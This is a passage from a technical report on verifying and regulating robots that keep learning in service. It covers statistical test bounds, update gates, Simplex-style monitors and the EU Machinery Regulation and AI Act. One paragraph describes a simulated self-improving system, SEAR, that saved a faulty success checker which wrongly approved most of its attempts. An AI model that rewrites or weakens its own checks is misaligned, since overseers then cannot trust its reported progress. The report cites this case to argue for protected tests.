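Δω = (3g/(2l) · sin θ + 3/(ml²) · A − bω) Δt

Here θ is the angle from upright, A is the motor's torque, l and m are the rod's length and mass, and g is gravity. The last term is friction, which grows with speed. In the ordinary version of this test, b is zero. Behdin and colleagues made it grow roughly with the square of time, with a little random variation. The reward at each step is

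r = −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001A²)

It is zero when the rod stands still and upright without any torque, and about −9.9 when the rod hangs motionless.

The learning agent used Sarsa(λ), an established reinforcement-learning method, with a simple value function instead of a deep network, and chose among seven torques. It ran for 250,000 steps without a reset and updated its policy throughout. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of the policy and ran it without further updates. The frozen policies therefore resemble a robot that gets periodic software releases more than one that keeps its first policy permanently.

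Once the learner had found a good policy on the ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies did as well as it did. On the rusting pendulum, the copies' performance deteriorated because those made when the hinge moved freely had never learned the larger torques needed to recover against heavy friction. The learner adjusted and stayed close to the best possible performance. The trend appeared across 30 runs, though individual runs failed in such different ways that, according to Behdin and colleagues, confidence intervals did not describe them well.

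The experiment shows that regular releases can fall behind when the machine changes quickly enough. But the learner has much better conditions than most robots do. It receives an exact reward at every step, and it only loses points if it drops the rod. The researchers also note that tuning the learning rate might reduce the gap.

The pendulum experiment did not include a fixed policy that estimates friction as it runs, as RMA does for a walking robot. Such a policy, trained on the full range of rust, might have matched the learner with its weights frozen. The experiment is therefore good evidence against fixed policies without memory, but weaker evidence against frozen weights in general.

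### Cursor Tab, Lyft and the missing robot

Both of the paper's successful deployments are software services. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The reward is based on whether the programmer accepts the suggestion. The training method needs data from the current policy, so the developers collect feedback, train and release a new model every 1.5 to 2 hours. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

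Cursor Tab receives frequent central updates, so the programmer's computer does not have to learn anything. It also gets far more feedback than any robot fleet. At 400 million requests a day, it collects as many responses in a minute and a half as Waymo gives rides in a week, though a ride involves many more decisions than one suggestion. A programmer can also dismiss a bad suggestion with a keystroke.

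Lyft's system matches drivers with passengers. Since 2021 it has updated its estimates from the outcomes of real matches, which matters because each match moves a driver and so changes the options for the next one. Lyft's developers credit it with millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Its decisions have physical consequences, but a poor one usually means a longer wait.

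Lyft's developers found that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before releasing the system worldwide, they ran switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems in live service and compare the results. They tested the learning system as a whole because its estimates would keep changing after approval. A robot maker that wanted its robots to learn on board would have to do something similar, but would also face some failures that are too dangerous to sample in live service.

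The paper's third case is about robots, but it includes no deployed robot that keeps learning. The paper describes how policies trained in simulation often fail on real hardware, and argues that no finite amount of training can close that gap. That is a reason to want robots to learn in service, and several experiments earlier in this report show that such learning can work for minutes or hours, but the case doesn't show that a company has run it safely for years.

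Behdin and colleagues concede that their position applies only when a trustworthy reward exists. They advise developers to ask whether the system gets continuing feedback, whether its performance declines without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is too costly, slow or ineffective. For systems that learn after deployment, they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy.

A home robot like NEO will often fail the first test because nobody scores most of its chores. Waymo comes much closer to passing all three. It has the Critic, its cars have repeatedly met conditions they handled badly, and the construction-zone update began about two months after the first recorded incident. But Waymo's most trustworthy feedback comes from comparing thousands of cars, which is a reason to speed up central learning before letting each car learn for itself.

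## Verifying a robot whose policy changes

Verification means producing evidence, by test or proof, that a system meets stated requirements. For a frozen neural network, most of that evidence comes from repeated trials. If a robot fails dangerously with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, it completes n trials without such a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

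p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. After 300 such trials, the bound is just under 1%. If one trial fails, it takes about 470 trials in total to show that the failure rate is below 1% with the same confidence.

The bound applies only to the version tested, under the test conditions. Trials at the same table with the same operator are not fully independent, so 300 of them can provide less information than the formula assumes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that claims about unfamiliar objects depend on the number of objects tested rather than the number of attempts. If a robot makes 300 attempts with ten different cups without a failure, the bound for cups in general is about 26%.

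Each attempt at making tea took the AgiBot robots about four minutes. At that pace, 300 trials take 20 robot-hours, or 75 minutes if sixteen robots share them, not counting scene resets. A maker can test a frozen policy once, but has to repeat the trials after every update to a changing policy, because new weights can alter the response to any input. The AgiBot learner sent out new weights after every 50 training steps, which left no time for such a test. Even 300 clean trials would only support a failure rate below 1%, which is a weak claim about dangerous failures, since a robot that made 20 attempts a day could still have one every five days. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the maker would need 30,000 clean trials, or 2,000 robot-hours.

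Comparing two versions of a policy also takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stopping as soon as the answer is clear can reduce the number of trials by up to 32%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) supplements a few real trials with many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one method of this type reduces the number of real trials by up to a quarter when simulated and real outcomes agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated.

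### The same test, a hundred times

Suppose a maker releases an update only after 300 clean trials. Whether a version passes depends partly on luck:

| True failure rate | Chance of 300 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

Suppose a 1% failure rate is just high enough to be unacceptable. If a trainer produces 100 versions that all fail at that rate, about 5 of them will pass the test, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. A trainer that keeps submitting versions until one passes will eventually release a bad one. The same test also rejects a quarter of the versions that fail only once in a thousand attempts.

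The maker can compensate by making each test stricter. To keep the total risk of a wrong approval at 5% over 100 updates, each test can have an error rate of only 0.05%. That takes 757 clean trials, or about 50 robot-hours per update. When nobody knows how many updates there will be, the maker can use a schedule from Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, which gives test number t an error rate of

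α_t = 6δ/(π²t²)

These rates never add up to more than δ, however many tests follow. With δ at 5%, the first update would need 348 trials without a failure, and the hundredth would need about 1,260.

### Limiting what may change

A maker can avoid repeated tests by verifying all the allowed changes to the policy before release. The maker chooses which parameters may change, sets a range for each, and shows that the robot meets its requirements at every value in the range. In service, the software keeps each parameter within its range. This method suits estimated conditions, such as RMA's eight extrinsics, and small corrections, such as the arm's offset b. It also gives a regulator defined limits to approve.

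A short calculation can verify the offset. Suppose the software may shift the joint's target by at most 0.05 radians, which moves the gripper by at most 2.5 cm. If the unadjusted policy keeps the gripper at least 4 cm from every shelf, any permitted offset leaves at least 1.5 cm. This assumes that the policy sends the same commands with and without the offset, but a policy that uses camera images may react to the shifted gripper and move it closer to a shelf.

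Without such an argument, the maker has to sample the range. Eleven offsets with 300 trials each take 220 robot-hours, which is a lot of testing, but the maker has to do it only once. Eight extrinsics with five values each give 390,625 combinations, far too many to test physically. The maker could draw a random combination for every trial, but the result would describe the robot's average performance over the range, not its performance at the worst point. If the robot always failed in 0.5% of the range, 300 random trials would miss the problem 22% of the time. A mathematical proof can cover the whole range, as the stability proofs for adaptive flight control do under their assumptions.

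Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, apply a related idea to path-following mobile robots. They prepare several backup controllers in advance and identify each one's region of attraction, the set of states from which it can bring the robot back under control. During operation, the software determines which region fits the current context and may switch backup controllers. The changes in service are therefore choices among options the engineers have already analysed. The system remained safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned from demonstrations. These results are evidence that engineers can verify a set of backup controllers, but they don't show that anyone can verify a large learned policy over a whole range.

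A fixed limit fails if the safe range depends on conditions not included in the limit, as the X-15's gain limits showed. Limiting the size of each step is not enough either, because 100 increases of 1% multiply a value by about 2.7. The limit has to apply to the policy's total distance from the verified version.

It is also hard to translate limits on a VLA policy's weights into limits on the robot's movements. Bounding the correction at the output, as BORA does with its factor λ, is easier. Another option is to limit each update to one skill. Ma and Wu note that old behaviour would not need re-testing if the maker could prove that an update cannot affect it. For example, a correction network that the software loads only for plugging in cables cannot change how the robot stacks cups, as long as the software always identifies the task correctly.

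### Testing each new version

If the policy's weights may change freely, the maker needs an update gate, a hard pass-or-fail check before each release. *ROBOGATE* (2026) observes that such checks are standard in software engineering but have no established equivalent in robotics. Waymo's safety board is a close equivalent for cars.

The core of a gate is a regression test, which repeats tasks that the old version could do, including ones that earlier versions failed. The software keeps a copy of the old version, freezes the candidate, and runs both from the same starting positions. Each pair of trials scores +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The candidate passes if its average score is clearly above zero on the new task and, on the old tasks, not clearly worse than a small permitted loss. A stricter gate requires evidence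 that the loss on the old tasks is smaller than the permitted amount.

Ma and Wu calculated how many trials the stricter version requires for three comparisons, with a total error rate of 5% and a permitted loss of 5 percentage points. A standard statistical bound, which uses only the fact that scores lie between −1 and +1, requires 4,229 pairs per comparison even if the two versions never disagree. Counting the disagreements directly reduces this to 117. Each pair is two trials, so the three comparisons take 702 trials, or about 47 robot-hours at four minutes per trial. Showing that the candidate has improved on the new task can take more trials.

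They then tested both gates in a very simple simulation, in which a robot pushes an object a set distance with a single action. Each of 32 runs introduced eight new tasks one after another, with up to 2,000 trials to check each update. On the same 256 updates, the standard bound accepted none, while the disagreement gate accepted 81, none of which broke the rules.

In a second experiment, the gate's decisions affected later learning:

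| Method | Success on all ten tasks at the end |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 31.4% |
| Every update adopted, trained on new data only | 28.1% |
| Every update adopted, with old data replayed | 100.0% |
| Disagreement gate | 59.6% |

The gate prevented the losses caused by careless training, but it also blocked useful updates, and replaying old data worked much better without it. The simulation has no cameras, sustained contact or dangerous failures, so the result suggests that gates may have this drawback on real robots but doesn't justify removing them.

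A gate that compares each candidate only with the original version can also miss forgetting. Suppose success on a task rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. The last version is within 5 points of the original, but it has lost nearly everything the robot learned. Ma and Wu therefore raise the standard whenever the evidence shows that a new version is at least as good as the stored one.

### A gate on a working robot

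*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* tests candidates during ordinary work. The robot runs a program that can call a VLA policy or scripted motions. After fine-tuning, the new version gets the first attempt at the skills it trained for, and the old version or a scripted motion takes over if it fails. At the end of a trial period, the software adopts the candidate only if

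success ≥ b − δ_task

r_new(s) ≥ r_old(s) − δ_skill

The first line compares the candidate's task success with the old version's recent rate, b. The second compares how often each previously improved skill s finishes, if there are enough calls to judge. The two δ values are the permitted losses. Because the old version can rescue a task after the candidate fails, a language model also checks whether the candidate itself performed the skills it trained for.

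On ten simulated tasks, the gate rejected 5 of 12 candidates. Average success in the final test was 73.8%, compared with 64.8% for the same system with a frozen policy. A system that trained on a fixed schedule and adopted every candidate reached 65.8%. That difference cannot be attributed to the gate alone, because the gated system also decided when to train.

On three physical tasks, the trial period was only ten attempts. One candidate passed, and the robot then succeeded in 70% of 20 tests, compared with 35% for the frozen system. The 95% confidence intervals, about 46% to 88% and 15% to 59%, overlap. On another task, the gate rejected the candidate, and both systems scored 40%. On the last task, the software did not trigger training and the robot also scored 40%. When the researchers trained a new version for that task anyway and skipped the gate, success was 20%.

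Ten attempts are enough to catch a candidate that has become much worse. But ten attempts without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%, so this gate is more useful for maintaining performance than for ensuring safety. The candidate also controls the robot during the test, which would be unacceptable if its mistakes could injure someone.

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) uses a stricter rule for improvements. It accepts a new version immediately only if the gain in success rate is at least 1.5w, where w is the uncertainty in the difference between the two versions' success rates. If the old version succeeds in 60% of 50 trials and the new one in 80% of 50, w is about 17 points, so the gain would have to reach 26 points. The gain here is only 20 points, so the new version would go to a second, paired test.

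All these gates depend on the software's ability to recognise success. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated system called SEAR. In one run, SEAR saved a faulty success checker, which later approved 699 attempts, 91% of them wrongly. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the checker reached 15.5% and 23.6%. The paper recommends a protected test whose scoring no update can rewrite. For a physical robot, this could mean separate sensors, stored measurements or a person who inspects the result.

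### High-confidence policy improvement

Robots already record thousands of attempts with their old policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses such records to judge a new policy before it runs. The user chooses a minimum performance ρ₋ and an error rate δ, and the algorithm guarantees that the probability of returning a policy that performs below ρ₋ is at most δ.

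The software splits the records into two parts. It uses one part to create a candidate and the other to estimate how well that candidate would have performed. Since the old policy chose the recorded actions, each attempt receives a weight:

w = product over all steps of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The software gives a recorded attempt more weight if the candidate policy would have been more likely to take the same actions than the policy used at the time. It multiplies each result by its weight, calculates a lower confidence bound on the average, and returns the candidate only if the bound exceeds the threshold ρ₋. Otherwise the robot keeps its old policy.

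The experiments used a four-by-four grid world, a standard simulated problem in which a car has to climb a hill, and real data from digital marketing. None involved a robot, and the method is harder to apply to long robot tasks. Making tea, for example, takes about 240 one-second action chunks. If the new policy is just 5% more likely than the old one to choose each recorded chunk, the weight is 1.05²⁴⁰, or about 120,000. A few attempts then dominate the average, and the bound becomes too wide to be useful. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) found in the hill-climbing problem that this kind of weighting could not be used to accept policies too different from the old one.

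Statistical tests that need less data give narrower bounds, but *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) explains that researchers call their results only "semi-safe" because the tests assume that averages follow a normal distribution, which may be false. The records also describe the robot's past condition, so the estimate may no longer hold if a joint has worn since then.

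Repeated updates are a problem here too. The original paper gave the risk of accepting a bad policy as at most 2δ over any number of updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ for k updates, up to a maximum of 1. If δ is 5%, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything.

### Staged release and rollback

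A candidate that passes these tests can still fail in untested conditions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends staged releases for software agents, with automatic rules for continuing or rolling back. In a shadow release, the new version receives live data but its output has no effect. In a canary release, it takes over for a small share of users.

Shadow policies and canary releases can both work for robots, but each has limitations. A robot never carries out a shadow policy's commands, so the test can reveal a strange command but not the situation it would lead to. It also misses small errors that build up over a long task. A canary release does reveal them, but it puts people near the first robots at risk. If five robots each make 20 attempts a day, it takes three days without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and thirty days for 0.1%. During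 that month, the rest of the fleet keeps running the old version, with its known faults.

Rollback means reinstalling the earlier version if the new one fails. Luo and colleagues point out that this restores only software, so it cannot repair a crushed object or a bent gripper. The old policy may also be incompatible with components that have changed since, such as a memory or a motion controller, so they recommend restoring a complete set of versions that work together. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, the trial of a rejected candidate fills the robot's memory with advice against using the VLA policy, which would discourage use of the older, better version. The software therefore marks such entries as unverified after every decision on a candidate.

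### A monitor and a backup controller

Because some bad policies will pass the checks before deployment, runtime assurance adds a separately verified monitor and backup controller. The monitor switches control to the backup when the main policy brings the robot near a safety limit. The classic form is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers and for updating control systems safely while they run.

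At each step the monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the robot safe after the main policy's next command. If so, the robot carries out the command; otherwise the backup takes over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The monitor and the backup can stay the same when the main policy changes, so in principle the engineers need to verify them only once.

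The backup need not be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) combine the approach with online learning in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. In their version, the system retrains the neural controller after it produces a potentially unsafe command, and can then return control to it. They demonstrated this on a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas. Training on each intervention reduces the number of later ones, although the retrained controller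 may still have faults that the monitor doesn't cover.

A shield works on individual actions. It compares each proposed action with formal rules, such as "never enter this region", and replaces any action that would break one. A control barrier function instead describes the safe states with a quantity h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The software permits only commands that satisfy

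h' ≥ −αh

where h' is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. If a wheeled robot must stay half a metre from people, then h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance in metres. With α at 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1.5 metres per second from two metres away, at 0.5 from one metre away, and not at all at half a metre. If the policy asks for more, the software sends the nearest permitted speed. This is gentler than a sudden switch to a backup, but the simple rule assumes that the robot reaches a commanded speed immediately.

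### When the monitor is late or its model is wrong

A robot that moves at speed v, responds after a delay t and brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, this is 0.86 metres. A monitor that starts the braking at that distance stops the robot just in time.

If the sensors detect a glass door only from half a metre away, the robot hits it at 1.2 metres per second, because the backup works perfectly but starts too late. If worn brakes or a wet floor reduce the deceleration to 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 1.43 metres to stop. The monitor still starts braking at 0.86 metres because its model of the body is out of date, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.1 metres per second. A simple defence is to measure the deceleration at every ordinary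 stop and lower the speed limit when it falls short. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes a related mechanism in a system called KnowBody, which rechecks the rules that depend on its body estimates whenever those estimates change.

A policy update can invalidate the monitor even if the robot's body stays the same. Luo and colleagues give the example of action scaling, the conversion between a network's output and a physical movement. If an update changes the movement for an output of 1 from 1 cm to 2 cm, a limit of 1 now permits twice the movement. They recommend recording which versions each safety check covered and marking the check as out of date when one of those versions changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that a learned controller should keep its authority only while the assumptions behind its safety hold.

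A monitor can't protect against a hazard that its designers left out. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without causing collisions, so a monitor that checked only for imminent collisions would not have intervened. The backup also needs a safe action to take. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but a walking robot that switches off its motors falls over, and an arm that freezes while pouring tea keeps pouring. For humanoids, Nguyen and colleagues describe SafeFall, which predicts unavoidable falls and moves the body into a position that protects vulnerable parts. Its developers tested it by pulling over a full-sized humanoid with a rope at 3 metres per second. SafeFall limits damage to the robot after every other safeguard has failed, but it doesn't protect a person standing beside the robot.

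### An admissible region for updates

Nguyen and colleagues combine all these methods in a single framework for humanoids. They require every update to stay inside an admissible region, which depends on the robot's current state, including its model of its own body. The region contains only changes that meet the robot's requirements for safety and for keeping its important skills. They arrange the checks in five layers, with the quickest first, so that an update that goes too far fails before it reaches simulation.

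| Layer | Function |
|---|---|
| Trust region | Limits how much a single update may change |
| Verification gate | Tries the update in a simulator or a learned world model before it reaches the robot |
| Monotonicity | Rejects any update that weakens a protected safety skill |
| Alignment check | Compares the robot's new goals with what its operator and users want |
| Human envelope | Lets people pause learning, restore an earlier version and lock critical components |

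The framework is a proposal, and nobody has tested the five layers together. Some of the individual methods have worked on hardware. A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles with a control barrier function built into its training. In another project, a G1 crossed a 20 cm wide beam twenty times without failure. By the formula at the start of this section, that supports a failure rate below 14% on that beam. Neither experiment tested a limit on the updates a robot makes to itself.

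For the human envelope, Nguyen and colleagues cite ShieldAgent, which checks software agents against written safety policies with a recall of 90.1%. They suggest that a similar system could check a robot's updates against safety standards. This is only an idea so far, and a system with the same recall would still miss about one violation in ten.

They also propose adjusting the size of the trust region to the world model's uncertainty. After a technician replaces the gripper, predictions about grasping would be uncertain, so the region would shrink and allow only small corrections. It would grow again as the robot gathered experience with the new gripper. This depends on reliable uncertainty estimates, because if the model made wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty, the region would widen when it should narrow.

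The survey's introduction and conclusion each list two main gaps, but only one gap appears in both. According to both, no current humanoid system protects safety-critical skills from being damaged by other updates. The second gap in the introduction is that existing safeguards largely do not cover changes to the robot's model of its own body. This is serious because the verification gate relies on that model, as the braking monitor did. The second gap in the conclusion is the lack of an accepted benchmark for robots that learn while their surroundings and bodies change.

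Ma and Wu's calculations suggest one reason why the protection of skills is missing. With ten comparisons, their gate that needs fewer trials still requires 222 pairs of trials per comparison at the eighth update, even when the two versions never disagree. That is 4,440 trials, or almost 300 robot-hours at four minutes each. A maker could run most of them in simulation, but would then depend on a simulator that may not match the worn robot.

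### Four measures over time

A one-day test measures how a robot performs with the current version of its policy. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures of how the robot changes over its service life. Suppose a humanoid completes 90% of its chores until a joint wears out and its success rate falls to 60%. Over the next three weekly updates, the rate rises to 70%, 80% and 88%. If recovery means returning to within 5% of the original rate, the robot must reach 85.5%, which it does after the third update.

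The adaptation rate is one divided by the number of updates until recovery, or 1/3. The transient cost adds up the performance lost along the way, including the first and last readings:

30 + 20 + 10 + 2 = 62 percentage points

At 100 chores a week, this amounts to 62 chores left undone. A robot that recovered in the same time but fell only to 80% at first would have the same adaptation rate but leave far fewer chores undone while it adapted.

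The forgetting rate is the average drop in each old skill from its best past level. If one of 20 skills falls from 95% to zero and the rest are unchanged, the forgetting rate is 4.75 points. It would be the same whether the robot had forgotten how to fold napkins, which would be tolerable, or how to stop when a child runs past, which would not. Separate results for every safety-critical skill therefore have to accompany the average.

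The safety-regression rate is the share of updates that leave the robot outside its admissible region. It counts minor and lethal violations equally. It also includes only detected violations, so a robot with a poor monitor can score better than one with a good monitor.

Nguyen and colleagues propose the four measures as a reporting standard but don't score any robot. They consider building the missing benchmark mainly an engineering task, because simulators, automatic scoring and test platforms already exist separately. The benchmark would have to introduce controlled changes to the robot's body and surroundings and keep testing a protected set of skills. It would also have to assign the tasks, since a robot that selects its own can raise its score by avoiding the ones it fails.

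## Legal rules for machines that change after approval

Product-safety law usually requires a manufacturer to show that a design is safe before selling copies of it. A robot that changes its own policy in service is no longer an exact copy of that design, so the law has to specify which changes the original assessment covers and which need a new one.

Suppose a hospital robot that delivers linen and meals has the same stopping distances as the robot in the previous section. At top speed, it must start braking 0.86 metres from an obstacle when its wheels are new and 1.43 metres when they are worn. One version of the robot estimates its condition by measuring its deceleration at every ordinary stop and putting the result into a fixed formula. Another version learns online. It uses a small neural network to decide when and how hard to brake, and retrains the network every night on the day's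 stops.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, a 2006 directive governs new machines, and machines placed on the market under that directive may remain on sale afterward. The regulation covers factory arms, warehouse robots and the delivery robot, but not aircraft or ordinary road vehicles, which have their own laws.

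Makers of most machines assess compliance themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories for which an independent body must do the assessment. Two of them involve learning. One is safety components that use machine learning to provide a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The other is machinery with such a system built in, where the compulsory assessment covers only that system.

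A safety function is a function that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Braking for a person in a corridor is a safety function, but choosing which lift to take normally isn't. A robot may therefore learn new delivery routes without entering these categories, provided that something else keeps people safe. Runtime assurance has a legal advantage here as well as a technical one, because a fixed monitor and backup controller can provide the safety function while the main policy keeps learning.

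If the learning is part of the safety function, the maker has three options, all of which begin before the robot enters service. An independent body, called a notified body, can examine a sample of the design, approve the maker's whole quality system, or check each machine individually. If the body examines a sample, product law normally requires the maker to report later changes that may affect compliance and to get further approval for them. The regulation does not settle whether the approved design consists of particular weights or of the training procedure and its limits. If it consists of particular weights, the delivery robot needs new approval every morning because its weights have changed. If it consists of the procedure and its limits, one approval might be enough.

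### Two readings of "self-evolving"

The regulation defines many terms, but not "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025), a product compliance website, reports considerable debate about the term among engineers and lawyers.

On a narrow reading, it covers systems whose behaviour continues to change in service. On a broad reading, it covers any behaviour produced by machine learning, including that of a network frozen at the factory. The difference matters for a camera system that uses a frozen network to detect people. Under the broad reading, it needs independent assessment. Under the narrow one, it probably falls into another category, protective devices that detect people, for which the maker may do the assessment if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. (Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting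 a law.)

The robot that retrains its braking network every night falls into the higher-risk category on either reading. The robot with the fixed formula probably doesn't, because calculating a deceleration from speed measurements is hardly machine learning. An estimator like RMA's is harder to classify, because its weights are frozen but its estimate changes the robot's behaviour several times a second.

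### Limits on learning and the records a maker must keep

The regulation permits learning in service, under conditions set out in its third annex. The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that could arise from "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not cause it to act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, including during a learning phase, in ways that could lead to hazardous situations.

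The maker of the estimating robot can meet the last condition by letting the software lengthen the braking distance, up to 1.43 metres, but allowing only a technician who has fitted new wheels to shorten it again. The two changes are treated differently because an estimate that is too low makes the robot brake early, which is usually harmless, while one that is too high makes it brake late.

Nightly retraining is much harder to justify. The maker would have to show that retraining could never produce weights that make the robot brake dangerously late, or add a fixed monitor that overrides the network, in which case the network arguably no longer provides the safety function. The regulation doesn't specify how likely a hazard must be before a change "could lead" to it. On a strict reading, hardly any neural network could keep learning how to brake while in service, because some sequence of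 bad data might always produce unsafe weights.

The regulation requires that a self-evolving machine allow recording of data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and that the data be kept for one year. Machines in general need a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, available for five years after each upload. Both records are kept only to demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request.

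The delivery robot would produce little data to store. If it stops 500 times a day and each record takes a kilobyte, a year of stops takes up about 180 megabytes. Nightly retraining would produce 1,825 versions in five years, and saving them all would take about 365 megabytes for a network of 50,000 four-byte weights. It isn't clear that the law requires saving every version, because "uploaded" describes a release sent to the robot better than weights the robot computed itself. A separate requirement partly fills this gap. The robot must always be able to identify the software it needs for safe operation, and must collect evidence of modifications to its software or configuration. A maker that saves every version would comply whether or not self-computed weights count as uploaded.

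The regulation also defines a "substantial modification", which can make whoever carries it out legally responsible as a manufacturer. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require new guards or protective devices, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Planned learning therefore doesn't count. Even unplanned learning might not count if restoring the old weights fixes the problem, because that requires none of these measures. The robot could still breach the safety requirements, and a national authority could order its recall.

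### What the AI Act requires of systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses learning after sale more directly. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components of products that require independent assessment under another EU law.

Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. Makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and mitigate any loops that remain. The delivery robot could easily develop such a loop. If it starts braking early and gently, it no longer collects data on hard braking, so its network gradually fits gentle stops and becomes unreliable in an emergency. The maker could counter this with regular full-force test stops in an empty corridor.

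Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition differs from the Machinery Regulation's, and a change can meet it without requiring a new guard.

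Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them by the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That description must include the technical means of keeping the system compliant.

Nobody can list in advance the weights a robot will learn, but its maker could specify what data it may learn from, how far its braking may change, and the test each new version must pass. The Act does not establish whether such limits are enough to make a change "pre-determined", or how narrow they must be. A promise that the robot will stop within 1.43 metres on any hospital floor is specific enough to test, unlike a promise that its braking will improve.

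### The 2026 Omnibus

A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the three provisions above unchanged but postpones the duties for high-risk systems. These now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Systems on the market before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendments don't specify whether accumulated learning can count as a design change.

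The Omnibus also moved machinery to a list of products regulated by their own sector's law. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to these products, and Articles 15 and 43 do not. Eurogip, a French occupational safety body, concludes that a machine maker will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The AI Act's requirements are supposed to reach robots indirectly, through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to add rules for high-risk AI to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The rules have to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The technical requirements include Article 15, so the new rules should cover feedback loops. Article 43 isn't on the list, so the rules may leave out its exception for changes determined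 in advance, although they should include the duty to document such changes. The Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification already excludes planned changes, but it is still unsettled what a notified body approves.

From January 2027 until the Commission's rules apply, the Machinery Regulation's own requirements will mainly govern the delivery robot. If the maker also sold a patient-carrying version that counted as a medical device in the EU, Articles 15(4) and 43(4) would apply directly to its high-risk AI from August 2028, because the Omnibus did not move medical devices. Different rules could then apply to the same learned braking depending on whether the robot carries linen or a person.

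The Omnibus also changed the test for safety components. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as convenience or performance optimisation, is not a safety component. But any system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as one, so a maker could not avoid the rules by describing adaptive braking as a way to reduce wheel wear.

In the EU, liability for injuries falls under a separate law, the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect comes from software that remained under the maker's control. Whether weights learned in a hospital remain under the maker's control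 will probably depend on who could stop or reset the learning.

### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

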